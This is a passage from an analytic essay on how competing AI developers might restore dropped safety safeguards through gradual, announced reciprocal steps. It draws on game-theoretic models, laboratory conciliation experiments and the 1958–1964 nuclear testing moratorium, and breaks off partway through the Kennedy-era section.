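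The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied when a workable step exists. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he argues that trustworthy players can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model with specific payoffs. Two sides, each either benign or hostile, play two rounds, and in each round they decide simultaneously whether to cooperate. A benign side's second-round payoffs, in thirds of a dollar, are 3 if both cooperate, 2 if it exploits the other, 1 if neither cooperates and 0 if the other exploits it. A hostile side's payoffs are the same except that it gets 3 for exploiting the other and 2 for mutual cooperation. First-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by the stakes, *α*. Each side knows its own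 type but not the other's, and its trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to the other being benign.

First-round cooperation proves that a side is benign when two conditions hold:

1. Faking must not pay. A hostile side that cooperates in the first round gives up *α*, whichever type it meets. In return it gains 2 in the second round if the other side is benign. It therefore prefers to defect at once if *α* ≥ 2*t*.
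2. Sincerity must be affordable. A benign side that cooperates gains *α* + 2 over the two rounds if the other side is also benign, and loses *α* if it is hostile. It is willing if *t*(*α* + 2) ≥ (1 − *t*)*α*. When trust is below one half, this means *α* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Trust | Smallest stakes that expose a hostile side | Largest stakes a benign side will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
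| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The first row fits the predictions Yoder and Haynes list for a trust level of one third. At stakes of 0.6 or less, hostile sides sometimes cooperate to appear benign. At 0.8 or 1, only benign sides cooperate, and at 2 nobody does. With these payoffs, some range of stakes works at every level of trust. Kydd concluded in a later book that benign states can always reassure each other, however little they trust each other at the start.

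The range narrows quickly, however. At a trust of 0.1, the stakes must fall between 0.19, which would prove nothing, and 0.26, which would be too dangerous. Few governments or companies could judge their situation that precisely. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test, low trust also hindered cooperation more than the model predicts.

The result also depends on the payoffs. In the table above, a hostile side gains 2 by exploiting its opponent in the second round, the same as a benign side gains by cooperating with another benign side. The two developers' payoffs are less favourable, since the exploiter gains 3 and the reliable company gains 2. With those payoffs in the same two-round game, the only workable stakes at 30% trust are between 0.53 and 0.55. Below a trust of 2/7, or about 29%, no stake works. The larger gain from cheating makes the exploiter more willing to take risks than the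 reliable company, so Kydd's condition fails. A market in which the winner takes most of the customers could have the same effect.

Even that sliver exists only because both sides move at once, so a faker risks meeting another exploiter. GRIT lacks this protection because the rival can wait for the developer's step before answering. That is why a faker had so little to lose in the one-tenth example. The developer could make faking riskier by letting the rival go first on some later steps, so that both take turns being exposed.

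A step works as a costly signal only if an exploiter loses more by taking it than a sincere developer does, so a large expense is not enough by itself. In Kydd's model, both types lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile type gives up a profit by cooperating. Suppose a developer answers its rival's step with a $10 million grant for safety research. The grant costs the same whether or not the developer means to cheat later. Now suppose the rival has restored a filter and some of its customers have left to look for a looser model. If the developer restores its own filter, it turns away the customers an exploiter would have wanted.

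Some signals harm the sender only if it breaks its word. Scholars of international relations call this tying hands, and the usual example is a public promise that would be embarrassing to abandon. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the penalty for breaking such a promise has to exceed what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. For the exploiter here, which gains 3 by ignoring a full restoration and 2 by matching it, any penalty above 1 would be enough. A safety framework that a developer can rewrite when it likes probably carries a much smaller penalty, at least where no law imposes one.

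### How fast the steps can grow

The developer's main mistake in the one-tenth example was its second step, which was nine times as large as the first. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson finds that when partners are unsure of each other, the best arrangements generally start small and grow, and that two good partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they are at first. Microcredit lenders already work this way, giving borrowers in good standing gradually larger loans (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021).

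*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) explains what limits how fast the stakes should grow. A manager hires a worker who may be the kind that eventually shirks. If the manager starts with minor projects, a shirker does little damage. But if important projects follow quickly, a shirker will behave well until they arrive. If the manager raises the stakes slowly, she finds out sooner whether the worker is a shirker, but waits longer for the benefits of trusting a good one.

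In their model, the first party sets the stakes, *α*, between 0 and 1 in each period. If the second party cooperates, both get *α* and the relationship continues. If it betrays, it gets *αx*, where *x* is its private temptation, and the relationship ends. Suppose each period is worth 0.8 of the one before. Cooperating forever at full stakes is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so a party with *x* above 5 will eventually betray.

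A rival with *x* = 10 gains 10*α* by betraying now, where *α* is the current stakes. If it waits one period, it gains *α* now and 0.8 × 10 = 8 times the next stakes. It betrays now only if the next stakes are no more than 1.125*α*, so a schedule that grows faster than 12.5% a period encourages it to wait. For a rival with *x* = 6, the limit is about 4%. Rivals for whom betrayal is only slightly better than honesty are the hardest to expose. A schedule that starts at a tenth of full stakes reaches full stakes after 20 increases at 12.5%, or 57 at about 4%.

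Even for a rival with an enormous temptation, the limit on step growth is 1/0.8, or 25% a period. If the developer makes each step twice as large as the last, no exploiter will reveal itself until the steps stop growing, which is when betrayal does the most harm. Osgood's rule that a step can be larger after a genuine answer therefore needs a limit on how much larger. *Starting Small*, an experiment with a prisoner's dilemma played twice, was built on the same principle, that the second round's stakes should be larger than the first's, but not by too much.

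A slow schedule tempts the developer too, because it will want to skip the remaining steps once it has good reason to trust its rival. It has such a reason when the rival is still cooperating at stakes where a certain kind of exploiter would already have betrayed. But an exploiter that expects the developer to skip steps will keep cooperating until it does. The original calculation has the same flaw, since the developer planned to treat one answer as proof of reliability, which gave an exploiter a reason to fake that answer.

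Hua and Watson address the problem by looking for plans that the first party would not want to change, even if it could do so at any time. In these plans, the stakes still start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and cooperation remains possible whatever the mix of types. Announcing steps in advance and taking them on schedule, which Osgood recommended for other reasons, may be useful here because a developer that has published its timetable will find it more awkward to rush.

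### Steps that nobody can take back

A developer can reverse most of the steps considered so far. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, examine the opposite case, in which neither side can ever reduce its cooperation. Their examples include destroying complex weapons, which are hard to rebuild, and installing expensive equipment to reduce pollution.

Both sides in the model know they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither is uncertain about the other. If one stops moving forward, the other can punish it only by withholding future steps, not by undoing earlier ones. The two sides therefore can't jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would have any steps left to withhold.

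In the simplest version, costs and benefits are proportional to the size of a step. Suppose a unit of a side's own cooperation costs it 1 per period, a unit of the other side's brings it 2, and the next period is worth 0.8 of this one. A side will take its step only if the other side's next step makes it worthwhile:

1 × (this step) ≤ 0.8 × 2 × (next step)

Each step must therefore be at least 1/1.6 = 0.625 times the one before, and on the best path it is exactly that. The first step covers 37.5% of the distance to full cooperation, the second 23.4%, the third 14.6% and the fourth 9.2%. After four steps the two sides have covered 85%, and they never reach 100%. If they valued the next period at half of this one or less, the steps could not shrink. They would eventually add up to more than full cooperation, so the two sides would never start.

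Cooperation falls further short of the full level if its benefits taper off. In another of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a side at level *c* loses *c*²/2 and gives the other side a benefit of *c*, so full cooperation is a level of 1. If the next period is again worth 0.8 as much as the current one, the best path starts at 0.4 and rises slowly towards 0.8. Close to full cooperation, one more joint step adds almost nothing to either side's payoff, but a side that skips it still gains noticeably.

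The steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model shrink, whereas those in Watson's grow, because the models deal with different difficulties. Watson's partners need to learn whom they are dealing with before they risk much, while Lockwood and Thomas's already know this but need to keep something in reserve. A developer restoring its safeguards would face both difficulties, so it might sensibly take growing steps while it is learning about its rival and smaller ones once most of the safeguards are back. This is an inference from two models that nobody appears to have solved together. Osgood's rules provide for steps to grow but include nothing about shrinking the later ones.

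Lockwood and Thomas also considered what happens if each side can take back a little of its cooperation in each period. Cheating becomes more profitable, because a cheat can reduce its cooperation instead of just not increasing it. Punishment also becomes harsher, because the other side can reduce its cooperation in response. They found that the harsher punishment outweighs the extra gain from cheating when each side can take back only a little, and in the proportional version it does so however much they can take back. If some cooperation can be reversed and both sides are patient enough, they can move to full cooperation immediately.

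By this reasoning, being able to drop most safeguards quickly is an advantage for a developer. But a step that is easy to undo is also easy to fake, since an exploiter can reciprocate today and reverse its step next month. It can also reverse all its steps at once. If both developers have restored three quarters of their safeguards and one secretly drops all of them, the other is exposed to three quarters of the full loss, or 1.5, however small the latest step was. How much it loses depends on how quickly it notices. The calculations with tenths left this out because they treated each exchange as final.

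Each developer would like its own steps to be reversible and its rival's to be permanent. A notice period might be a tolerable compromise. If both promise to announce any relaxation 60 days ahead and to phase it in, each can still retaliate, but neither can drop all its restored safeguards at once. This resembles the partial reversibility in Lockwood and Thomas's model, provided the developers keep the promise.

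### The last step

Suppose two developers agree to restore their safeguards in ten equal steps, with the first leading and the second answering each time. Both know that the second is an exploiter, which gains 0.2 by matching a step and 0.3 by ignoring it. After the tenth step, the first developer has nothing left to withhold, so the second will ignore that step. The first developer foresees this and won't take it. That makes the ninth step the last, and the same reasoning removes it, then the eighth, and so on back to the first, so the first developer never starts. Lockwood and Thomas note the same result for people contributing to a joint project with a fixed final date.

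The argument fails if nobody knows which step is the last. If the process continues after each step with probability *w*, matching every step is worth 0.2/(1 − *w*) to the exploiter and ignoring one is worth 0.3, so it does at least as well by matching when *w* is at least 1/3. This is the same threshold as for tit-for-tat earlier, except that the exploiter now discounts later steps because they might not happen, rather than because it is impatient.

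Leaving the number of steps vague won't help for long, however, because restoring safeguards has an obvious end point. The two developers will still be competitors after the tenth step, and each can relax its safeguards again if the other does. A developer can therefore treat full restoration as the start of a standing arrangement in which both must keep their safeguards in place. An exploiter that ignored the tenth step would then risk the other developer reversing the first nine.

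A reward for finishing could also keep the process from unravelling. Lockwood and Thomas describe a version of the joint project that gives everyone a bonus on completion. In the example above, a bonus of more than 0.1 for matching the tenth step would make the exploiter match it, so the unravelling would never start. A large customer could provide such a bonus by buying only from developers that have restored every safeguard on a list.

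Unravelling also requires a rival that would cheat at the end. A company with assurance-game payoffs would not, because it gains 0.2 by matching the last step and only 0.1 by ignoring it. If both developers have such payoffs and each knows the other does, they can announce the final date without harm. But it is hard for them to know each other's payoffs, so the early steps need to provide evidence of them.

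In AI development, the last step may come when one developer gains a large enough technical lead, instead of on a set date. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft about races between states, consider a leader that offers to pay a laggard to stay out of the race. The laggard refuses because it foresees that the leader will stop paying once the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader share some of its discoveries instead, which keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Similarly, if an AI developer expects to pull far ahead, its rivals have little reason to reciprocate its steps if they think it will soon stop caring how they respond.

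### What the models recommend, and where companies differ

In the models, the best first step is close to the largest that the developer could withstand losing, because everybody is likely to reciprocate a much smaller one. Later steps should grow by a few per cent to perhaps a fifth, then shrink as the safeguards near completion. These figures depend on invented payoffs and would change with them. The models also support steps that a developer can undo, but not all at once or in secret. Several of the assumptions behind this advice look doubtful for AI companies.

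Some safeguards are hard to restore a tenth at a time. If a developer restores a biological weapons filter for a tenth of its traffic, an attacker can keep trying until a request goes through unfiltered, so the public gains almost nothing. Release delays and the computing used for monitoring are easier to divide. For example, a two-week delay has some value even if the goal is three months. If the smallest useful step for one safeguard is larger than the developer can risk, the developer may have to start with a different safeguard.

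The models also assume that each side knows the payoffs and can estimate the probability that the other is acting in good faith. A developer would have to guess at both. It can risk 43% at 30% confidence but only 25% at 20%, and few executives could say which of the two confidence levels they held. Most of the models also include only two sides. If one of five rivals reciprocates, the developer learns something about that company but little about the others.

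Companies also change. Signalling models usually treat a side as having a fixed character that its actions gradually reveal. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem. Officials leave, the people who stay change their minds, and a signal that was honest when a government sent it may stop being informative. They are writing about states, but a company can replace its chief executive or come under pressure from new investors within months. A rival's early answers therefore become less reliable evidence as time passes, and a slow schedule leaves more time for this to happen.

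The most important doubt may be about how fast the stakes grow. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which powerful AI makes future gains so large that a hostile government would willingly accept the present disadvantages of looking restrained. The same could happen between companies. A developer controls the size of its steps but not the value of the market. If each step covers the same share of its safeguards while the value of winning customers rises by 20% between steps, the stakes also grow by 20%. In Watson's arithmetic, the exploiter with *x* = 10 starts to wait at 12.5%. To keep the real stakes from rising too fast, the developer would have to make its steps smaller over time, and might then never finish.

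## Whether people answer a conciliatory step: laboratory experiments

In the models of step size, players calculate their moves. Since the 1960s, psychologists and political scientists have had real people play similar games to see whether they reciprocate a conciliatory step. Many do, particularly when the other player announces its steps honestly and can retaliate. However, most of these people were students playing for small sums, and a simple game can't test some of Osgood's rules.

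### An arms race with poker chips

In 1965, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, had 64 pairs of male students play an arms race with poker chips. Each player began with 20 chips, white side up, and could turn any number of them over to blue. For half the pairs, the white side showed a missile and the blue side a factory. Each factory cost its owner 1 unit and gave the other player 2, the same ratio as in Lockwood and Thomas's simplest model. A player's payoff was therefore twice the other player's factories minus his own:

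| | Other builds 0 | Other builds 10 | Other builds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You build 0** | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| **You build 10** | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| **You build 20** | −20 | 0 | 20 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma that allows small steps, whereas the usual version has only two moves. If the other player turned over none, a player who turned over two chips lost 2 units, and one who turned over all 20 lost 20. A unit was worth a fifth of a cent, so even complete one-sided disarmament cost only four cents a game.

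The players sat in separate booths, could not talk, and learned each other's choices after each of 55 games. By the last five games, 26 pairs had disarmed almost completely and 17 were still almost fully armed. The other 21 were in between.

Pairs that turned over more chips early were more likely to end up disarmed. In the first five games, players in the pairs that eventually disarmed turned over an average of 8.5 chips, compared with 4.8 in the pairs that stayed armed. In 14 pairs, only one of the two players turned over more than half his chips during those games. Ten of these 14 pairs (71%) ended up disarmed, compared with 16 of the other 50 (32%).

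This is weaker evidence for going first than it looks, because the players chose their own moves and willing players may have met willing partners. At the start, even the less generous player in the pairs that disarmed turned over 6.6 chips on average, compared with 5.6 for the more generous player in the pairs that stayed armed.

In the pairs that stayed armed, some players made a generous move in the first five games, got nothing back and mostly gave up. In the in-between pairs, one player often kept making such moves in games six to ten while the other ignored them. Pilisuk and colleagues concluded that an initiative doesn't produce a cooperative pair unless the other side answers it quickly. That counts against Osgood's rule of continuing to make conciliatory moves for a considerable period without an answer. However, cooperation in the in-between pairs rose gradually throughout the session,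 and some of these pairs were still disarming when it ended, so persistence may have worked, but slowly.

In the pairs that disarmed, it was also more common than in other pairs for both players to have been exposed early on, each having disarmed further than the other at least once. This fits the earlier suggestion that two developers should take turns going first. Again, the experimenters did not control who was exposed, so the exposure may have been a result of goodwill instead of a cause.

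Players' personalities explained little about whether they disarmed. Pilisuk and colleagues measured five traits, including willingness to take risks and support for international cooperation, and found that none differed significantly between the three kinds of pair. One active supporter of disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense, saying he couldn't resist the challenge. Pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well did disarm more often, but with so many comparisons, one positive result could be due to chance. The missile and factory labels made no difference to how many pairs disarmed.

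Pairs that began with 15 games of a slower version were more likely to disarm than pairs that began with the fast version, even though the payoffs were identical. In the slower version, players reached each decision through 20 small moves, turning at most two chips at a time, and saw the other's choice only at the end. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave people time to see the situation differently. They also considered that players given 20 chances to turn over a chip might turn some over out of boredom.

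### Announced steps against tit-for-tat

To find out whether one side's behaviour causes the other's, experimenters replaced one of the players with a program and let the subjects believe they were facing a person. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, did this in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with 32 individuals and 32 groups. The program followed one of four strategies:

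- GRIT, with a general statement of its intentions, an announcement of each choice, and some retaliation if the subject exploited it
- competition, with announcements used to deceive
- tit-for-tat, with no announcements
- cooperation in half the rounds, as a control

GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other three strategies, from both groups and individuals. The result for groups is encouraging because companies decide in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. But if the experimenters divided the subjects evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals faced each strategy, so they could easily have missed a modest difference between groups and individuals.

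In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time without announcing anything, and by the end GRIT's advantage had disappeared. Subjects who had faced a deceptive program cooperated about as much as those who had faced GRIT. Either steady cooperation had led the other subjects to cooperate more, or the GRIT subjects had started to exploit a partner that no longer retaliated.

A later experiment makes the first explanation less likely. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. Each then played ten rounds against a program that cooperated half the time, which gave them little reason to trust it. For the next ten rounds the program switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or unexplained constant cooperation. Only GRIT led people to cooperate, and it worked on competitors as well as cooperators.

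The competitors' response is the most useful result for a developer that doubts its rivals. Tit-for-tat generally works on people who want to earn as much as they can, but not on those who want to beat their partner. When Lindskold and colleagues asked the subjects afterwards what they thought of other people, the competitors considered people in general more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. Some competitors may therefore have been competing because they expected to be cheated. In the terms used earlier, they may have been playing an assurance game with a low *p*, in which case an honest, announced step gave them a reason to raise *p*.

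Both experiments came from Lindskold's group at Ohio University, so it matters whether other researchers get the same result. Stone (1996), in *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race*, tested 40 people in a prisoner's dilemma with six levels of cooperation. Cooperators and competitors again responded equally well to GRIT. The program used GRIT with every participant, so the study supports the finding about competitors but doesn't test whether GRIT works better than tit-for-tat.

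That second finding is less secure. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) had people play a later version of his arms race game against programs and found that tit-for-tat and a conciliatory strategy were both "markedly effective" at producing disarmament. Tit-for-tat may do better when people can cooperate by degrees. A player who tries one extra factory gets one in return and can try two next time, whereas a player with only two choices has to risk cooperating fully to find out whether the other side will reciprocate.

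GRIT and tit-for-tat also work well in sequence. Patchen (1987) reviewed the evidence in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* and concluded that the effective policy is general reciprocity, plus unilateral initiatives when both sides are stuck in competition. In experiments with programmed partners, people also cooperate more with a tit-for-tat player that has first cooperated unconditionally for a while, and the effect grows as this opening gets longer, at least up to ten rounds. Two developers could likewise use GRIT to start cooperating and then switch to something closer to tit-for-tat.

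### Which of Osgood's rules earned their place

Of GRIT's elements, announcing steps in advance has the best support. In the 1983 experiment, GRIT combined announcements, initiative and retaliation. The tit-for-tat program could retaliate but never took the initiative, the constantly cooperative program took the initiative but never retaliated, and neither announced its steps. Announcement is the likeliest reason for GRIT's success because it is the only element missing from both of the strategies that failed. The experiment doesn't prove this, because GRIT was also the only strategy to combine initiative with retaliation.

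People may not recognise a conciliatory step unless it is explained. One of Pilisuk's players at first thought his generous partner was "stupid letting me win like that", and only later realised that the partner was trying to get them both to disarm. Other experimenters have found that people reciprocate more when the side making a concession says that it aims for mutual cooperation.

Announcements alone are not enough. The deceitful program in the 1978 experiment also made them, but it did worse than GRIT. This fits Osgood's rule that a side must carry out each step it has announced. However, the deceitful program was also competitive, so its poor results can't be attributed to the lying alone.

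The evidence is mixed on Osgood's insistence that the initiator stay able to defend itself, but two findings support it. People reciprocate concessions most readily from a stronger partner and least readily from a weaker one. This may be because a weak player's generosity looks like an attempt to appease them, or because they see that they can't exploit a strong player. People also tend to exploit programs that always cooperate.

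How much the initiator should actually retaliate is less clear. In one of Lindskold's experiments, a programmed opponent answered the subject's attacks with harsher, milder or equal penalties, or none at all, and then began promising to cooperate. Subjects who had received equal penalties at first cooperated more than those who had received harsher or milder ones, but the difference soon faded. The opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse. In a later game with 120 subjects, GRIT combined with full tit-for-tat did no better than GRIT alone. A developer probably needs to show that it could respond to exploitation, but the experiments give it little reason to answer every lapse.

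Osgood also wanted steps to be easy to verify. In Pilisuk's 1984 game, players could ask to inspect each other's weapons before the round's final move, and some used the inspections to deceive. Some also launched surprise attacks out of fear, even when the attacks had almost no chance of success. A frightened player may therefore ignore a step that should have reassured him, judging by the payoffs alone.

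The games were too simple to test two of Osgood's rules. He advised taking steps in different fields and letting the opponent choose how to answer, but a player who can only turn over chips has one field and one kind of answer. The experiments therefore don't show whether a developer that restores a biological weapons filter would recognise a rival's release delay as an answer.

The 1978 and 1983 experiments also left out the graduated part of GRIT. Their programs varied how often they cooperated, instead of starting with a little cooperation and increasing it.

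### How large a first step people believe

Yoder and Haynes tested the size of the first step in the two-round game described earlier. Their 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, played it between 24 and 43 times, with a new random partner every time. Both players knew the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The value of the first round ranged from one fifth to twice that of the second. After the first round, players could earn 50 cents by correctly guessing whether their partner was benign.

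Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had been worth between 0.4 and 1 times as much. They were less likely to cooperate when the first round had been worth 0.2 times or twice as much as the second. Kydd's model predicts this pattern at low trust, but it also appeared at high trust, where the model predicts that benign players will cooperate at any of these stakes.

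The reason also matched the model. At the lowest stakes, hostile players often cooperated to hide what they were, and benign players made fewer than 60% of cooperative first moves. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85% of these moves, but few of them dared to make one. The subjects understood this at least roughly, since their confidence in a cooperative partner rose more when the stakes had been higher.

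These percentages suggest how much a rival's answer should raise a developer's confidence. Suppose half of all players are benign, which is the average of the three levels of trust. A cooperative move that raises the probability that a player is benign from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. For a developer that starts out 30% confident in its rival, the same evidence raises that to only about 39%, well short of the 57% that the earlier two-step plan needed. A move that raises the probability from 50% to 85% would take the developer from 30% to about 71%, but a developer with so little confidence could not risk the large first step this requires. The calculation applies students' behaviour to companies with different payoffs, so the exact figures mean little, but it supports the earlier advice against a very small first step.

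The experiment gave little support to Kydd's optimism about low trust, even though it was designed to fit his model. When players knew that their partner had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at the middling stakes. The model predicts that they should always succeed for at least one of those stakes. Across all 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts complete success in 14, but the actual success rates were far lower.

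Developers that have watched each other drop safeguards would probably start with low trust too. But they would have some advantages over these students, who could not explain their moves and never played more than two rounds with the same partner. Talk can help even when the speaker gives up nothing by talking. In another arms-race experiment, theory predicted that everyone would arm if they could not communicate, and communication made people less likely to arm.

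### From students to companies

The failures probably carry over to companies despite the small sums, since students who won't risk four cents on a stranger are unlikely to become more trusting with a company at stake. Whether the successes carry over is more doubtful, because a student who answers a conciliatory step gives up a few cents of possible profit, while a company might give up a large customer.

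The initiator in Lindskold's experiments was a program, so it was not subject to fear or to pressure from investors to stop restraining itself after a year without an answer. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a side that follows GRIT faithfully, but not whether a company could follow it. Pilisuk's experiments are a better guide to that question because they used real players. In the pairs that stayed armed, the players mostly gave up on conciliation within ten games.

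They gave up even though persisting would have cost them little. A player who turned over five chips alone for ten games lost 50 units, or ten cents. If his partner then matched him for the other 45 games, he gained 225 units. All 55 games took about an hour and a half. A developer that takes one step every three months would need almost 14 years for as many rounds, and ten unanswered steps would take two and a half years. Few chief executives could defend waiting that long to a board, and by then the models in question would be long out of date.

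These experiments, like most of the models, had only two sides, so a student who cooperated did not have to worry that a third player would take everything while the first two learned to trust each other.

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI, has more players and a more realistic setting. People play governments and technology companies racing to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the three lead facilitators, who had run 43 games over almost four years. A race between the companies usually developed. Players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation was hard and usually came only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising the companies or forming a partnership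 with them. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety.

These are the facilitators' recollections of a game designed around a race. There was no comparison group, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not set out to test GRIT, so the games can't show that an announced, gradual strategy would have failed. They do suggest that people playing AI companies rarely reach mutual restraint without help, and that a rival would have good reason to doubt an announcement about safety. Announcements are the part of GRIT that seems to have worked best on students.

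## Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1964: restraint lost and regained

The nuclear powers once had to restore restraint after abandoning it, much as AI developers would after a relaxation cascade. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and 1962 became the busiest year of testing in history. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that ended their tests everywhere except underground. President Kennedy's speech that June, which included a unilateral pledge, looks very much like the opening of Osgood's strategy.

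### A moratorium made of separate promises

The moratorium grew out of a unilateral Soviet step. After calling on the United States and Britain to join it, the Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests. According to the National Security Archive (2003), this put great political pressure on Washington because people around the world had come to fear radioactive fallout. The pressure took months to have an effect, and the United States kept testing through the summer. It conducted 77 tests in 1958, more than in any earlier year.

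President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether secret tests could be detected. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume testing. All three countries then hurried through a last round of tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

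The United States stopped testing on schedule, but the Soviet Union continued. On 7 November, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union had carried out its last test of the year four days earlier. Under strict tit-for-tat, the United States would have resumed testing in response to a Soviet series that had already ended.

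After that, the two governments made different promises. On 28 August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to Papers Past's *Atom Tests*, a New Zealand newspaper report from the time. The United States extended its suspension only to the end of the year. Starbird's *Record of Cabinet Meeting by Starbird*, notes by an Atomic Energy Commission official, gives one reason. American underground tests in October 1958 had suggested that the Geneva monitoring system would work less well than the experts thought. The National Security Archive adds that the new American data exaggerated the problem. On 29 December, Eisenhower's (1959) *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce any resumption in advance.

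Neither side tested for another 20 months, so a loose arrangement can continue after its terms expire. But this one had no inspectors, and the governments had never agreed on whom it covered. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb on 13 February 1960, and tested twice more that year and twice in 1961. France belonged to NATO, and the Soviet pledge depended on what "the Western Powers" did, without naming them. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, the Czechoslovak government defended it in a statement to the United Nations, partly on the grounds that the Western powers had not stopped. Five French tests can hardly have threatened the Soviet Union, so they were more an excuse than a cause. An AI developer that makes its restraint conditional on what "competitors" do leaves room for the same excuse unless it names them.

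The negotiators in Geneva came close to replacing these promises with a treaty. By spring 1960 they had agreed to ban everything except small underground tests, which a further moratorium would cover. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of that moratorium. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have settled both points ended without an agreement.

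### The collapse of 1961

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. These are the yearly totals from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
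| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 6 |

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out 175 tests between them, 58% more than in 1958. From 1958 to 1962, a period that includes the rushes to test before and after the moratorium, they averaged 71 tests a year, compared with 48 in 1957. The moratorium postponed testing but doesn't seem to have reduced it.

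In the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), written about a week after the announcement, American intelligence agencies gave two main reasons for the Soviet decision. The first was that the Soviet military had a growing list of things to test, especially for missile defence, and Khrushchev had said his military leaders were pressing him. The second was that he was failing to get his way over West Berlin. The Soviet Union had staged an air show, suspended troop cuts and raised its defence budget without changing the West's position, so it turned to nuclear testing as a more frightening measure. The CIA also thought Soviet leaders had begun 1961 expecting the United States to test first and take the blame. When it had not done so by July or August, they had to decide whether to go first.

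This is one side's guess at the other's motives during a crisis. Khrushchev himself said his government had resumed testing "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany (Realtime 1960s, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). On either account, a dispute about something other than testing helped end the restraint.

The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed testing. The CIA estimated that the Soviet government had decided to do so in late July, after preparing its test sites for many months. American officials learned of the announcement shortly beforehand through intelligence channels, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But the United States had dismantled much of its testing infrastructure during the moratorium and could not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union.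 The notice period suggested earlier for AI developers would have the same weakness if a developer could finish its preparations in secret before giving notice.

Kennedy first responded by joining Macmillan on 3 September in proposing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union immediately stop testing in the atmosphere (Kennedy and Macmillan, 1961, *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*). Two days later he limited American tests to the laboratory and underground, where they would produce no fallout, and left the offer open until 9 September (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). This is roughly the response Osgood's rules imply when an opponent exploits a step, which is to restore the balance without going further and remain open to agreement. Khrushchev rejected the offer on the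 last day. Accepting it would have meant abandoning a long-prepared test series after barely a week.

Wenger and Suri (2000) argue in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* that Kennedy also needed to convince his European allies that he would not negotiate over Berlin from weakness. West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted clear Western superiority rather than a balance. Kennedy therefore risked losing support within his own alliance if he showed restraint towards the Soviet Union.

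### Kennedy's speech and the steps that followed

Negotiations continued through 1962 but stalled over inspections. American officials had at first wanted to inspect 20 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union. They lowered that to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

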